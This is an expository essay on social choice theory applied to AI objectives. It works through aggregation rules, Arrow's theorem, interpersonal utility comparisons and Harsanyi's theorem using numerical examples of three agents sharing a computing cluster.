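# Choosing a common objective for many AI agents: social choice theory and the original position

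## Background: objectives, aggregation rules and the questions to be answered

When a decision affects several agents with different objectives, someone has to choose how to combine those objectives into one. Developers face this problem when they train a single AI model on the judgments of many people, and when they set many AI agents to work on shared machines. Two bodies of theory offer a justification for the choice. Social choice theory, which economists have developed since the 1950s, derives rules for combining objectives from general conditions, or axioms. The original position, a thought experiment from moral and political philosophy, justifies a rule on the grounds that people would choose it without knowing whose place in the group they would occupy. Both approaches can be tested on whether they single out one ranking of the options and whether that ranking holds when circumstances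 change.

### Reward functions and utility functions

An AI agent's objective is what its developers built or trained it to pursue, and it often takes the form of a reward function. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes reinforcement learning as a method in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal from its environment. The reward function calculates that signal from the state of the environment, the agent's action and the state that follows. Training raises the expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, describe several agents in one environment, where each agent has its own reward function but its reward depends on the actions of all the agents.

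A utility function is built from an agent's preferences. Someone who watches an agent pick tea over coffee and coffee over milk learns how it ranks the three drinks, but not how strongly it prefers one to another. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts, Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more, and John von Neumann later published a simpler version of the idea. If an agent prefers policy P to policy Q, and Q to policy R, we can offer it a choice between Q for certain and a lottery that yields P with some probability and R otherwise, and vary the probability until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at 3/7, Q's utility is three sevenths of the way from R's to P's. The utilities 12, 8 and 5 for P, Q and R fit this, since 3/7 × 12 + 4/7 × 5 = 8.

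Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist whenever preferences over lotteries meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences are transitive. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses the agent's preference between them. If the agent prefers one lottery to a second and the second to a third, then it prefers some mixture of the first and third to the second, and the second to some other mixture of the first and third.

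Multiplying the agent's utilities by 10 and adding 100 gives 220, 180 and 150, which represent its preferences just as well, because 3/7 × 220 + 4/7 × 150 = 180. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the general result that a utility function over lotteries is unique up to positive affine transformation. This means that multiplying it by a positive number and adding any constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. The preferences fix the ratio between the agent's own gains (4 from Q to P, against 3 from R to Q), but not the unit or zero point of its utilities. One agent's choices therefore can't establish that its 12 is larger than another agent's 9. That is an interpersonal comparison, and it needs evidence from another source.

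Different reward functions can also produce the same ordering of policies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that two reward functions rank an agent's possible policies the same way exactly when one can be turned into the other by positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, such as two. Potential shaping adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving, which shifts every policy's expected total by the same amount. S'-redistribution moves reward among the states that might follow an action without changing the action's expected reward.

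The reward hypothesis is the claim that expected total reward can express every goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) ties it to the four conditions above. Those conditions guarantee a number for each whole history of what an agent has done and observed, but a reward that depends only on the agent's most recent experience needs a further axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing a goal as a single reward function also assumes that any two outcomes can be compared and that any two values have a common measure. Every rule that adds or multiplies utilities makes the same assumptions.

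### Profiles, aggregation rules and the Pareto condition

A profile is a list of objectives, one for each agent. An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes a profile and returns one ranking, one objective or one choice. Examples include majority voting and dictatorship, in which one fixed agent's ranking always prevails. If three voters each back one of two options, there are 8 possible profiles. A rule can assign either option or a tie to each profile, so the counting formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. Choosing among them without being arbitrary requires reasons, and axioms state such reasons precisely enough to use in proofs.

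The Pareto condition, one of the most widely accepted axioms, requires an aggregation rule to prefer one option to another if every agent does. An AI agent "prefers" an option here if it scores higher on the agent's objective, which implies nothing about feelings. *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (2026) applies a related term to the options themselves, defining an allocation as Pareto optimal if no alternative is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one. The Pareto condition rules out waste, but it doesn't help when one agent's gain is another's loss, and those are the cases people want a rule for.

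### Who chooses the rule

In the most familiar situation, one AI system serves many people. Developers of language models collect people's judgments of sample outputs, fit a reward model to them (typically a neural network that scores outputs in line with those judgments) and then train the language model to earn a high score. The fitting step assumes that everyone's judgments reflect a single true reward function, apart from noise. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that when people's preferences differ, this step is in effect a rule for aggregating them, and a rather opaque one. The choice of rule can matter a good deal. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, and three voting methods each pick a different winner from the same rankings. The Borda count awards two points for a first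 place and one for a second. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places and counts again. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time and, where the majorities form a cycle, drops the narrowest one. Gabriel also worries that, because people hold reasonable but contrasting beliefs about value, whoever picks the principles for a powerful system may impose their own on everybody else.

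A designer may instead have to set one objective for many AI agents that have no say in it. In a traffic example from Rădulescu and colleagues, the designer's measure might combine pollution with how fairly waiting time is divided among vehicles. If all the agents share the same reward and utility function, the group is in principle a single agent that controls everyone's actions, although the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. A designer who wrote the agents' reward functions also does not need to ask the agents what those functions are.

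Choosing a rule is harder when many agents do it together, because each controls only its own actions and may have its own agenda. Rădulescu and colleagues imagine a group of friends who each send an agent to settle on a holiday. Everyone will get the same hotel, beach and museums, but each friend values the package differently. The agents can bargain over it, or an outside observer can look for the fairest package. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) similarly compares selfish turn-by-turn bargaining with the outcome that a central planner would assign by maximising the sum or the product of the players' rewards. The planner's outcome may well be better for the group, but a real negotiation has no planner, so the agents need an incentive to reach that outcome themselves.

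### A numerical example

Three AI agents, A, B and C, share a computing cluster, and one of three policies must govern how they divide it. Policy P favours A and B heavily, Q is a compromise, and R gives all three the same utility. Utilities are measured from a baseline of 0, which each agent gets if the cluster stands idle. A's utility is 12 under P, 8 under Q and 5 under R, as in the lottery above.

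Three aggregation rules are the main candidates. The utilitarian rule chooses the option with the largest weighted sum of utilities, Σ wᵢuᵢ, where every weight wᵢ is 1 in the unweighted version. The maximin rule chooses the option whose worst-off agent has the highest utility, so it maximises min uᵢ. The Nash product rule chooses the option with the largest product of the agents' gains over their fixed baselines, Π (uᵢ − dᵢ), where dᵢ is agent i's baseline.

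| Policy | A | B | C | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 9 | 1 | 22 | 108 | 1 |
| Q | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 256 | 4 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

The utilitarian rule picks P, the Nash product rule picks Q and the maximin rule picks R. Moving from Q to P adds 5 to the combined utility of A and B and subtracts 3 from C's, so the sum rises by 2. The Nash product depends on proportional changes, and it falls because the same move multiplies A's gain by 1.5 and B's by 1.125 but divides C's by 4. Maximin considers only the worst-off agent's utility, which is highest under R, at 5. The Pareto condition does not settle the choice, because A and B rank the policies P, Q, R while C ranks them R, Q, P, so all three agents do not agree on any pair.

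The axiomatic approach to resolving the disagreement is to state conditions that any acceptable rule must meet and prove which rules meet them, but Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule meets every condition on one modest-looking list. The original-position approach is to ask what someone would choose behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing whether they will turn out to be A, B or C, and to treat that choice as the fair answer.

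### Determinate and stable answers

A set of premises is determinate if it fixes one ranking of the options, apart from ties. The Pareto condition and the table together are not determinate, since they permit every possible ranking of P, Q and R. If we add the premise that the unweighted sum decides, the ranking is P, Q, R, provided that a unit of utility means the same for all three agents. That proviso is itself a substantial premise. An argument can look determinate merely because someone assumed a common scale of utility without saying so.

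An answer is stable if it survives a stated change, and five kinds of change matter. One is a change of scale. C's programmer could have doubled every reward without changing C's behaviour. The policies would then be P = (12, 9, 2), Q = (8, 8, 8) and R = (5, 5, 10), and all three rules would pick Q. With a factor of ten, the sum rule picks R (the sums for P, Q and R are 31, 56 and 60) and the minimum rule picks P (the minimums are 9, 8 and 5), the reverse of their original choices. The product rule picks Q at any factor, because the factor multiplies all three products equally. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, find the same pattern in a small two-player game. They calculate the ratio of the best attainable welfare to the welfare the players reach when each acts for itself. Tripling one player's payoffs doesn't change the players'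 behaviour, but it raises the ratio from 3/2 to 13/8 if welfare is a sum. If welfare is a Nash product, the ratio stays at 9/4.

This is an advantage for anyone who doubts, as *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) does, that the needs of different users fit on one universal scale. The advantage is less clear if that doubt is mistaken, because the Nash product rule would also ignore the difference if C really had ten times as much at stake as the table implies.

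An answer is stable across options if adding or removing an option does not reorder the rest. All three rules meet this condition when the utilities are fixed, because they score each policy separately. Stability can fail under a common remedy for the scale problem, which rescales each agent's utilities so that its worst option counts as 0 and its best as 1. With the original options, P still has the highest rescaled sum, 2.00 to Q's 1.93. Suppose a fourth policy is added, leaving the cluster idle, which gives every agent 0. This becomes every agent's worst option, so the other rescaled utilities change, and Q wins by 2.36 to 2.20.

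New information can also overturn a choice. Suppose C's utility of 4 under Q is the average of two equally likely outcomes, 8 if its jobs turn out small and 0 if they turn out large. If the jobs are small, Q becomes (8, 8, 8) and all three rules pick it. If they are large, Q becomes (8, 8, 0) and the product rule picks R instead. Revising a choice in light of new information is often sensible, so this instability is a defect mainly where the agents had to commit beforehand. Gabriel similarly asks that people continue to endorse principles for AI after seeing them in practice.

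Agents may also misreport their utilities. If a planner has to ask for the utilities and C claims ten times its true figures, the sum rule switches from P to R and C's true utility rises from 1 to 5. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026) notes that the utilitarian sum has this weakness and the Nash product does not. However, the product is protected only when an agent multiplies all its figures by the same factor. A can still make the product rule choose P by reporting 3 for both Q and R instead of its true 8 and 5, which gives products of 108 for P, 96 for Q and 75 for R. An answer is stable against misreporting when no agent can gain by a false report. Economists who work on mechanism design look for payment systems that achieve this, but Rådulescu and colleagues warn that these systems typically require agents to state their preferences exactly and the planner to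 find optimal or near-optimal policies.

Renegotiation matters even when everyone has been honest. Agents that accept a policy may reopen the question later, when one of them has a better or worse alternative. Rădulescu and colleagues observe that a binding negotiated agreement can sometimes leave every agent better off than any arrangement from which nobody would want to deviate. If the agreement isn't binding, the outcome depends heavily on each agent's fallback, which is what it would get without a deal. If A could get 6 by taking its jobs to another cluster, it would walk away from R. If a breakdown would leave C at −5 instead of 0, C's gains over the baseline become 6, 9 and 10. The Nash products are then 648, 576 and 250, so the rule now picks P, the policy that C likes least.

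## What can be aggregated from rankings alone, and what comparisons add

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority voting uses only the agents' rankings, so the scale of their utilities doesn't matter. However, it sometimes fails to produce a ranking. Suppose A, B and C must divide 12 processors, and each wants as many as possible for itself. Proposal X gives them 6, 4 and 2, Y gives them 4, 2 and 6, and Z gives them 2, 6 and 4. A then ranks the proposals X, Y, Z, while B ranks them Z, X, Y and C ranks them Y, Z, X. A and B prefer X to Y, A and C prefer Y to Z, and B and C prefer Z to X, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If the agents vote on one pair and then put the winner against the remaining proposal, the result depends on which pair they vote on first. Starting with X against Y leads to Z, starting with Y against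 Z leads to X, and starting with X against Z leads to Y.

Arrow asked whether any other procedure does better. His theorem, in the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), concerns a finite group of agents, at least three options and five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible profile of rankings. Three options allow 13 rankings, counting ties, so three agents have 13³ = 2,197 possible profiles.
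- Social ordering: the result is complete, meaning that it compares every pair of options, and transitive, meaning that it never runs in a cycle.
- Pareto condition: the rule agrees with any strict preference that all the agents share.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the rule's ranking of two options depends only on how the agents rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no agent whose strict preferences the rule always follows.

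No rule meets all five. Majority voting fails only the second.

*The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) sets out a standard proof of Arrow's theorem, which works by finding smaller and smaller decisive groups. A group is decisive if the rule ranks one option above another whenever all its members do, whatever everyone else prefers.

The proof first shows that if a group can get its way on one pair of options when everyone else disagrees, it can get its way on every pair. Suppose the rule ranks X above Y when everyone in group G prefers X to Y and everyone else prefers Y to X. Now let G's members rank X first, Y second and Z third, and let everyone else put Y first and order X and Z however they like. Nobody's preference between X and Y has changed, so the rule still ranks X above Y, by independence. Everyone prefers Y to Z, so the rule ranks Y above Z, by the Pareto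 condition. It must then rank X above Z, by transitivity. We assumed nothing about how the other agents rank X and Z, so G gets its way on that pair whatever they prefer. The same reasoning extends to every other pair, which makes G decisive.

Now take any decisive group with two or more members and split it into G₁ and G₂. Give G₁ A's ranking from the processor example (X, Y, Z), give G₂ B's ranking (Z, X, Y), and give everyone outside the group C's ranking (Y, Z, X). Everyone in the group prefers X to Y, so the rule ranks X above Y. Only G₂ prefers Z to Y, so if the rule ranks Z above Y, G₂ is decisive by the previous argument. If it doesn't, Y is at least as high as Z, so X is above Z by transitivity. Only G₁ prefers X to Z, so G₁ is decisive by the same argument.

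The Pareto condition makes the whole group decisive at the start. With agents A, B and C, splitting the decisive group at most twice leaves a single decisive agent, who is a dictator. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) describes the decisive groups more abstractly as an ultrafilter, which contains exactly one side of every two-way division of the agents. When the number of agents is finite, an ultrafilter always contains a group of one.

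The splitting step uses Condorcet's cycle. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) makes the connection exact by proving that any rule satisfying the other four conditions must produce a cycle for some profile. Learning from data does not avoid the problem. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) proves a similar impossibility for mechanisms that use only a sample of a population's preferences. In that result, a decisive group gets its way with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows.

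### Which premise could a designer give up?

Unrestricted domain seems the easiest condition for a designer of AI agents to drop, because someone who wrote all the agents' reward functions already knows the profile and may need a rule for that profile alone. The economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson defended this kind of single-profile aggregation. Independence compares a rule's results across profiles, so it doesn't constrain a rule that covers only one. Only the Pareto condition then constrains the ranking, and the designer has no guarantee about what the rule will do after someone retrains or replaces an agent.

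A less drastic restriction is to admit only single-peaked profiles, in which the options lie along a line and each agent likes them less the further they are from its favourite, in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such agents always yields a ranking, with the median agent's favourite at the top. Policies P, Q and R fit this pattern. A and B like P best and C likes R best, so the majority ranking is P, Q, R. The result would be the same if C stood to lose 300 instead of 3 by moving from Q to P. The processor proposals do not fit the pattern, and dividing a fixed stock among self-interested agents is a common task.

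A designer who needs only one policy, not a full ranking, might drop the requirement of a social ordering. Allan Gibbard found that it helps little to require transitivity of the rule's strict preferences but not of its ties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's other conditions then produce an oligarchy, a group that gets its way when it is unanimous and in which every member has a veto. If A, B and C are all oligarchs, they are not unanimous on any pair of policies, so P, Q and R tie. Choosing without any underlying ranking also has problems. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) discusses two requirements on choices. Contraction consistency requires that an option chosen from a large set is still chosen from any smaller set that contains it. Expansion consistency requires that an option chosen from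 each of two sets is also chosen from the two combined. Majority voting on the processors must violate contraction consistency, because whichever proposal it picks from the three would lose to one of the others if only those two were available. The paper proves that even weakened forms of expansion consistency conflict with other reasonable conditions on voting.

A designer may also have reason to override the Pareto condition. If all three reward functions omit the cluster's energy use, the agents may unanimously prefer a wasteful policy, which the designer need not adopt. But dropping the condition does not remove the dictator. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) report a theorem by Krause that, in place of the Pareto condition, requires only that the rule be indifferent when every agent is. The rule still ranks policies by the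 agents' preferences in a fixed order of priority, except that it may now leave out some agents' preferences and reverse others.

Non-dictatorship can sometimes be given up with little loss. An assistant that works for one customer, for example, should follow that customer's ranking. Arrow's "dictator" also need not control anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a conformist on a committee of three who always adopts a neighbour's preferences. He is always in the majority, so he counts as a dictator although he only follows. On the shared cluster, however, if A were a real dictator, B's and C's rankings would count only when A is indifferent.

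The Borda count violates the remaining condition, independence, because the points an option earns from an agent depend on how many other options the agent ranks below it. In the running example, P wins with 4 points to Q's 3 and R's 2. Suppose someone adds S and T, which all three agents consider worse than Q. A and B now rank the options P, Q, R, S, T, while C ranks them R, Q, S, T, P. Q wins with 9 points to 8 each for P and R, although no agent has changed how it ranks the original three. Anyone who can propose options can therefore influence the result, and an agent can get a similar effect by misreporting where it ranks the losing options. Iain McLean defends independence, arguing that voting methods without it are grossly manipulable. Gerry Mackie replies that the condition also excludes relevant evidence, such as what American voters in 2000 thought of Ralph Nader when the question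 is how they ranked Al Gore against George W. Bush.

Developers of language models have often given up independence of irrelevant alternatives without deciding to. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, cite work showing that training on people's pairwise judgments can amount to a Borda count, which violates that condition. If giving up independence is unacceptable, the remaining option is to give the rule more information than rankings contain.

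### Why utility numbers alone do not help

Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework so that a rule receives the agents' utility functions. Independence then means that the ranking of two options depends only on the agents' utilities for those two. Sen observed that the utilities don't help if we rule out interpersonal comparisons. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, explain that this is because comparing the sizes of two gains requires utilities for at least three options. If agent A's utilities for P, Q and R are 12, 8 and 5, its gain from Q to P is four thirds of its gain from R to Q. But when the rule ranks P against Q, the only utilities of A's it can use are 12 and 8, and a change of unit and zero can turn those into 1 and 0 or any other pair in the same order. The rule can therefore use only A's preference for P over Q, so it still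 depends on rankings alone and Arrow's theorem applies.

D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) prove the same result differently. They first show that, under these conditions, the rule must rank options by some weighted sum of utilities whenever those sums differ. Moving from Q to P raises A's utility by 4 and B's by 1, and lowers C's by 3. If the weighted sum is higher for P, multiplying C's utilities by a large enough factor makes it higher for Q, unless C's weight is 0. But C's unit is arbitrary, so changing it must not change the ranking, and C's weight must therefore be 0. Applying the same argument to other pairs of options shows that all but one of the weights must be 0.

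### What each kind of comparison supports

Sen and his successors define which comparisons are legitimate by specifying which changes to the utilities must leave the ranking unchanged. The fewer changes this invariance requirement covers, the more information the rule can use. In the table below, aᵢ and bᵢ may differ between agents, b without a subscript is the same for all of them, and every multiplier is positive. Every rule must also satisfy independence, except that the product rule relaxes it so that the ranking can depend on the baseline.

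| Comparable across agents | Changes that must not matter | Rule | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | uᵢ → aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ | Dictatorship | Pareto |
| Gains and losses | uᵢ → aᵢ + buᵢ | Unweighted sum | Strong Pareto, anonymity |
| Levels | uᵢ → φ(uᵢ), with one increasing φ for all | Lexical maximin | Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, minimal equity |
| A fixed baseline dᵢ | (uᵢ − dᵢ) → bᵢ(uᵢ − dᵢ) | Nash product | Pareto, anonymity, continuity |

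Strong Pareto requires the rule to rank one option above another if it is better for at least one agent and worse for none. Anonymity requires that swapping the agents' names does not change the result.

d'Aspremont and Gevers prove the result for the sum with an argument that they adapt from the mathematician John Milnor. It can show why P must beat Q in the running example. Compare Q = (8, 8, 4) with an imaginary policy P′ = (12, 7, 1), which has the same sum. Anonymity lets us sort the two lists into (4, 8, 8) and (1, 7, 12). Since each zero point is arbitrary, we can subtract the smaller number in each place from both lists, which leaves (3, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 4). Sorting and subtracting once more gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and these are the same list in a different order. The rule must therefore be indifferent between Q and P′. P gives B 2 more than P′ does and costs nobody anything,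 so P beats Q.

The worst-off agent has 4 under Q and only 1 under P′, but after the first subtraction only the difference of 3 remains. Utilitarians are often criticised for ignoring how utility is distributed, and here they ignore it because of a premise about measurement. Anyone who thinks that C's low level under P matters should reject that premise.

If a rule can compare levels but not gains, its ranking cannot depend on whether a better-off agent loses a lot or a little when a worse-off agent gains. d'Aspremont and Gevers add separability, the condition that agents who are indifferent between all the options have no influence. They show that when two agents disagree and everyone else is unaffected, the rule must either always favor the worse-off agent or always favor the better-off one. Minimal equity excludes the second possibility. The result is lexical maximin, or leximin, which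 compares the worst-off agents first, then the second worst-off if those are tied, and so on. Leximin ranks (1, 9, 9) above (1, 5, 5), while plain maximin treats them as equally good and so violates strong Pareto.

The core of the argument comes from Peter Hammond's 1976 work. In the running example, it goes from Q = (8, 8, 4) to R = (5, 5, 5) in small steps. First, A falls to 5 while C rises to 4.5. C is worse off than A both before and after, so C's preference decides and the change is an improvement. Lowering B to 5 while raising C to 4.9 is an improvement for the same reason. The result is (5, 5, 4.9), and R is better than that by strong Pareto. In these steps A and B lose 3 each for gains to C of 0.5 and 0.4, and the argument would work equally well if they lost 3,000. As d'Aspremont and Gevers note in 2002, the principle sets no limit on the ratio of loss to gain, which is why it is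 controversial.

Comparing both gains and levels allows both the sum and leximin, so it doesn't settle the dispute between them. Both rules remain invariant when everyone's utilities undergo the same change of unit and zero, and both satisfy independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity. Each becomes the only rule left when we forbid the use of some of this information. A designer who can make both kinds of comparison needs an ethical reason for choosing between the two rules.

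The Nash product lets each agent use its own unit but needs a fixed baseline. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, call the baseline the origin and assume that it is one of the worst states for everyone. Shilov and colleagues relax independence so that the ranking of two outcomes may also depend on one reference outcome, and assume that every agent does better than the baseline. A weighted product then follows, and anonymity makes the weights equal. This is because taking logarithms turns a change of unit into a shift of the zero point. For example, doubling C's gains over the baseline adds log 2 to the logarithm of each gain. Milnor's argument therefore applies to the logarithms, and the option with the largest sum of logarithms also has the largest product.

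The baseline must be fixed. Suppose the rule had to ignore both separate changes of unit and an equal shift in everyone's zero. Adding 20 to all the utilities, doubling C's, then subtracting 20 from all of them and halving C's leaves A's and B's utilities unchanged but raises C's by 10. A rule that ignored each of these steps would therefore have to ignore a shift in C's zero alone, and d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that this puts it back in the class where only dictatorship is possible.

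The next table applies several changes of scale to P, Q and R, keeping the product rule's baseline at 0.

| Change | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | Q | R |
| Multiply C's utilities by 10 | R | Q | P |
| Add 10 to C's utilities | P | P | P |
| Add 10 to everyone's utilities | P | P | R |
| Take the square root of everyone's utilities | Q | Q | R |

Adding 10 to C's utilities gives P = (12, 9, 11), Q = (8, 8, 14) and R = (5, 5, 15). The products become 1,188, 896 and 375, so the product rule now picks P. The minimum rule also switches to P, because C is no longer the worst-off agent under any policy. The sum rule's choice stays the same, since all three totals rise by 10. Taking square roots of the original utilities instead changes the sum rule's choice to Q, because it shrinks A's large gains by more than C's small ones (the sums become 7.46, 7.66 and 6.71). It doesn't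 change the minimum rule's choice, because square roots preserve the order of the levels.

### Which comparisons a reward function allows

The programmers of A, B and C can each independently apply positive scaling and potential shaping to their agent's rewards, which changes the unit and zero of its expected totals but not its behaviour. The agents' behaviour therefore supports only the top row of the first table. To avoid a dictatorship while keeping Arrow's other conditions, a designer needs information that the agents' behaviour does not provide.

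For the product rule, that information is an agreed baseline outcome. Suppose C's programmer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each of 100 time steps, which raises C's total by 10 whatever happens. The value of an idle cluster to C also rises by 10, so C's gains over it are still 1, 4 and 5 and the rule still picks Q. The shift in the table misleads only a designer who still treats 0 as C's baseline. A more serious limitation is that every gain must be positive. If two agents fall below the baseline, their losses multiply to a positive number, so gains of (−2, −3, 5) would give a product of 30.

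Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objects that under the product rule, a barely noticeable change for someone very badly off can outweigh enormous changes for others. For example, gains of (50, 50, 0.05) beat gains of (100, 100, 0.01) because their products are 125 and 100. This objection is powerful if we know that the three agents' scales match. If we don't, the third agent's 0.05 might represent more than the others' 50, and the product rule is much easier to defend.

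Adding up agents' utilities requires a common unit, and designers can sometimes build one in. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) proposes a test for such a unit that does not require inspecting the agents' internal workings. There must be a change to the outcome that can be made in any amount t and raises every agent's utility by exactly t. If each agent's reward were the value of its finished jobs plus its stock of credits, giving every agent t more credits would pass. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who uses such a unit and accepts Arrow's other axioms must maximise the sum.

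Scores from a learned reward function can appear to share a unit across people when they don't. Reward models commonly assume that the probability of a person preferring one output to another depends on the difference between the two scores. Doubling every score changes these probabilities, although adding a constant doesn't, so the data do determine a unit. But that unit reflects how consistently a person chooses. Someone who picks the same answer 99 times in 100 will get a larger score difference than someone who picks it 60 times in 100, even if the second person has far more at stake. Adding these scores across people therefore gives the most weight to those who choose most consistently.

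There may be more than one legitimate common unit. Caradonna and Raines show that three well-known methods each amount to adding utilities in a different common unit. One adds von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, as John Harsanyi proposed. Another rescales each agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. The third is the Nash product, which adds logarithms. If the agents' preferences over lotteries are varied enough, every ranking that passes their test comes from one of these methods or a simple combination of them. That narrows the choice considerably, but the planner still has to choose the unit, which determines how much each agent's gains will count.

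## Weighted sums: Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and the choice of weights

In his 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi justified adding utilities without starting from any interpersonal comparison. He instead required the group to rank lotteries as well as certain outcomes. Suppose that each agent's preferences over lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, that the group's ranking meets them too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every agent is. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem states that the group's utility must then be a constant plus a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, c + Σ wᵢuᵢ.

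### Why the group's utility is a sum

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves the theorem for two people sharing fruit, and the same argument works for the shared cluster. Suppose the cluster can also serve a single agent, which gives A 12, B 9 or C 1 and leaves the other two with 0. Compare two lotteries. The first yields policy P, worth (12, 9, 1), with probability 1/3 and an idle cluster otherwise. The second yields each of the three single-agent outcomes with probability 1/3. The lotteries differ only in whether the agents gain together or separately. Under both, A has a 1/3 chance of 12, B has a 1/3 chance of 9 and C has a 1/3 chance of 1, so every agent is indifferent and the group must be too. If the group's utility for an idle cluster is 0, its utility for P must equal the sum of its utilities for the three single-agent outcomes.

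Each agent's contribution is also proportional to its utility. For A, an outcome worth 8 is as good as a 2/3 chance of 12 and a 1/3 chance of 0. If the other agents get 0 either way, the group must also rank the two equally, so giving A 8 adds two thirds as much to the group's utility as giving A 12. The same reasoning applies to any other number and to the other agents, so the group's utility for P is 12w_A + 9w_B + w_C.

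Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a short proof that doesn't need outcomes in which only one agent benefits. He writes each utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome. If the group's list were not a weighted sum of the agents' lists plus a constant, some small shift in the probabilities would change the group's expected utility but no agent's. The group would then prefer one of two lotteries that every agent considers equally good. This proof allows negative weights, since a group that wanted to minimise the sum would also be indifferent whenever all the agents were. Requiring the group to follow the agents' shared preferences, as well as their shared indifference, rules out such a group. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, note that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, but later authors have proved the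 theorem in several ways.

### What the theorem leaves open

The Pareto condition permits every ranking of P, Q and R if it is applied only to those three, but it excludes some rankings if it is also applied to lotteries over them. A lottery with a 1/3 chance of P and a 2/3 chance of R gives the agents expected utilities of 7.33, 6.33 and 3.67. All three agents prefer Q, which gives them 8, 8 and 4. A group that ranked Q below both P and R would have to prefer the lottery to Q, which would violate the Pareto condition, so the group cannot rank Q last.

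The four remaining strict rankings are all possible, depending on the weights. If A and B each have a weight of 1, anyone who can set C's weight can choose the policy: P wins when C's weight is below 5/3, Q wins when it is between 5/3 and 6, and R wins when it is above 6.

The theorem can also be stated with an unweighted sum, which makes it look more egalitarian than it is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that each agent's unit of utility is arbitrary, so we can always choose units that already include the weights. Doubling C's weight has the same effect as doubling all of C's utilities. The forum post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that the original theorem lets some people's utilities count for more than others'. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining an impartial observer with an equal chance of being each person.

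### Does the sum measure welfare?

Utilitarians want to add up welfare, meaning how well things go for each person. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's theorem instead adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, separates their objection into two parts. First, these utilities may put outcomes in the same order as welfare does without matching the relative sizes of the gains. Second, even if each person's utilities track their welfare exactly, the theorem doesn't imply equal weights. Greaves disputes the first part but accepts the second.

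The running example illustrates the disputed point. Suppose the numbers for P, Q and R measure welfare, but the agents are cautious and rank lotteries by the expected square root of their welfare. Their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are then the square roots, whose sum is highest for Q, as we saw earlier. With equal weights, Harsanyi's theorem therefore leads to Q, while adding up welfare itself leads to P.

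Harsanyi replied that if a planner already uses these utility functions to represent people's interests, refusing to call them measures of welfare is only a "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks this reply misses Sen's point, but she defends Harsanyi on other grounds. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" had no precise scale. People could say that one outcome was better for someone than another, but their use of the words didn't settle whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. On this view, Harsanyi was free to make the scale precise, and his dispute with Sen is about what a word means. Sen thought we could judge the sizes of welfare gains by introspection. If introspection is good evidence about those sizes, Sen's question has a substantive answer and Greaves's defence fails.

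Even if the dispute is verbal, a planner still has to decide whether the agents' caution should affect the choice. A planner who ignores it may choose an option that every agent likes less. Suppose every agent can have either a welfare of 4 for certain or an even chance of 9 and 0. The cautious agents all prefer the certain 4, because its square root is 2 and the gamble's expected square root is 1.5. A planner who maximises expected welfare would impose the gamble on all of them, because its expected welfare is 4.5.

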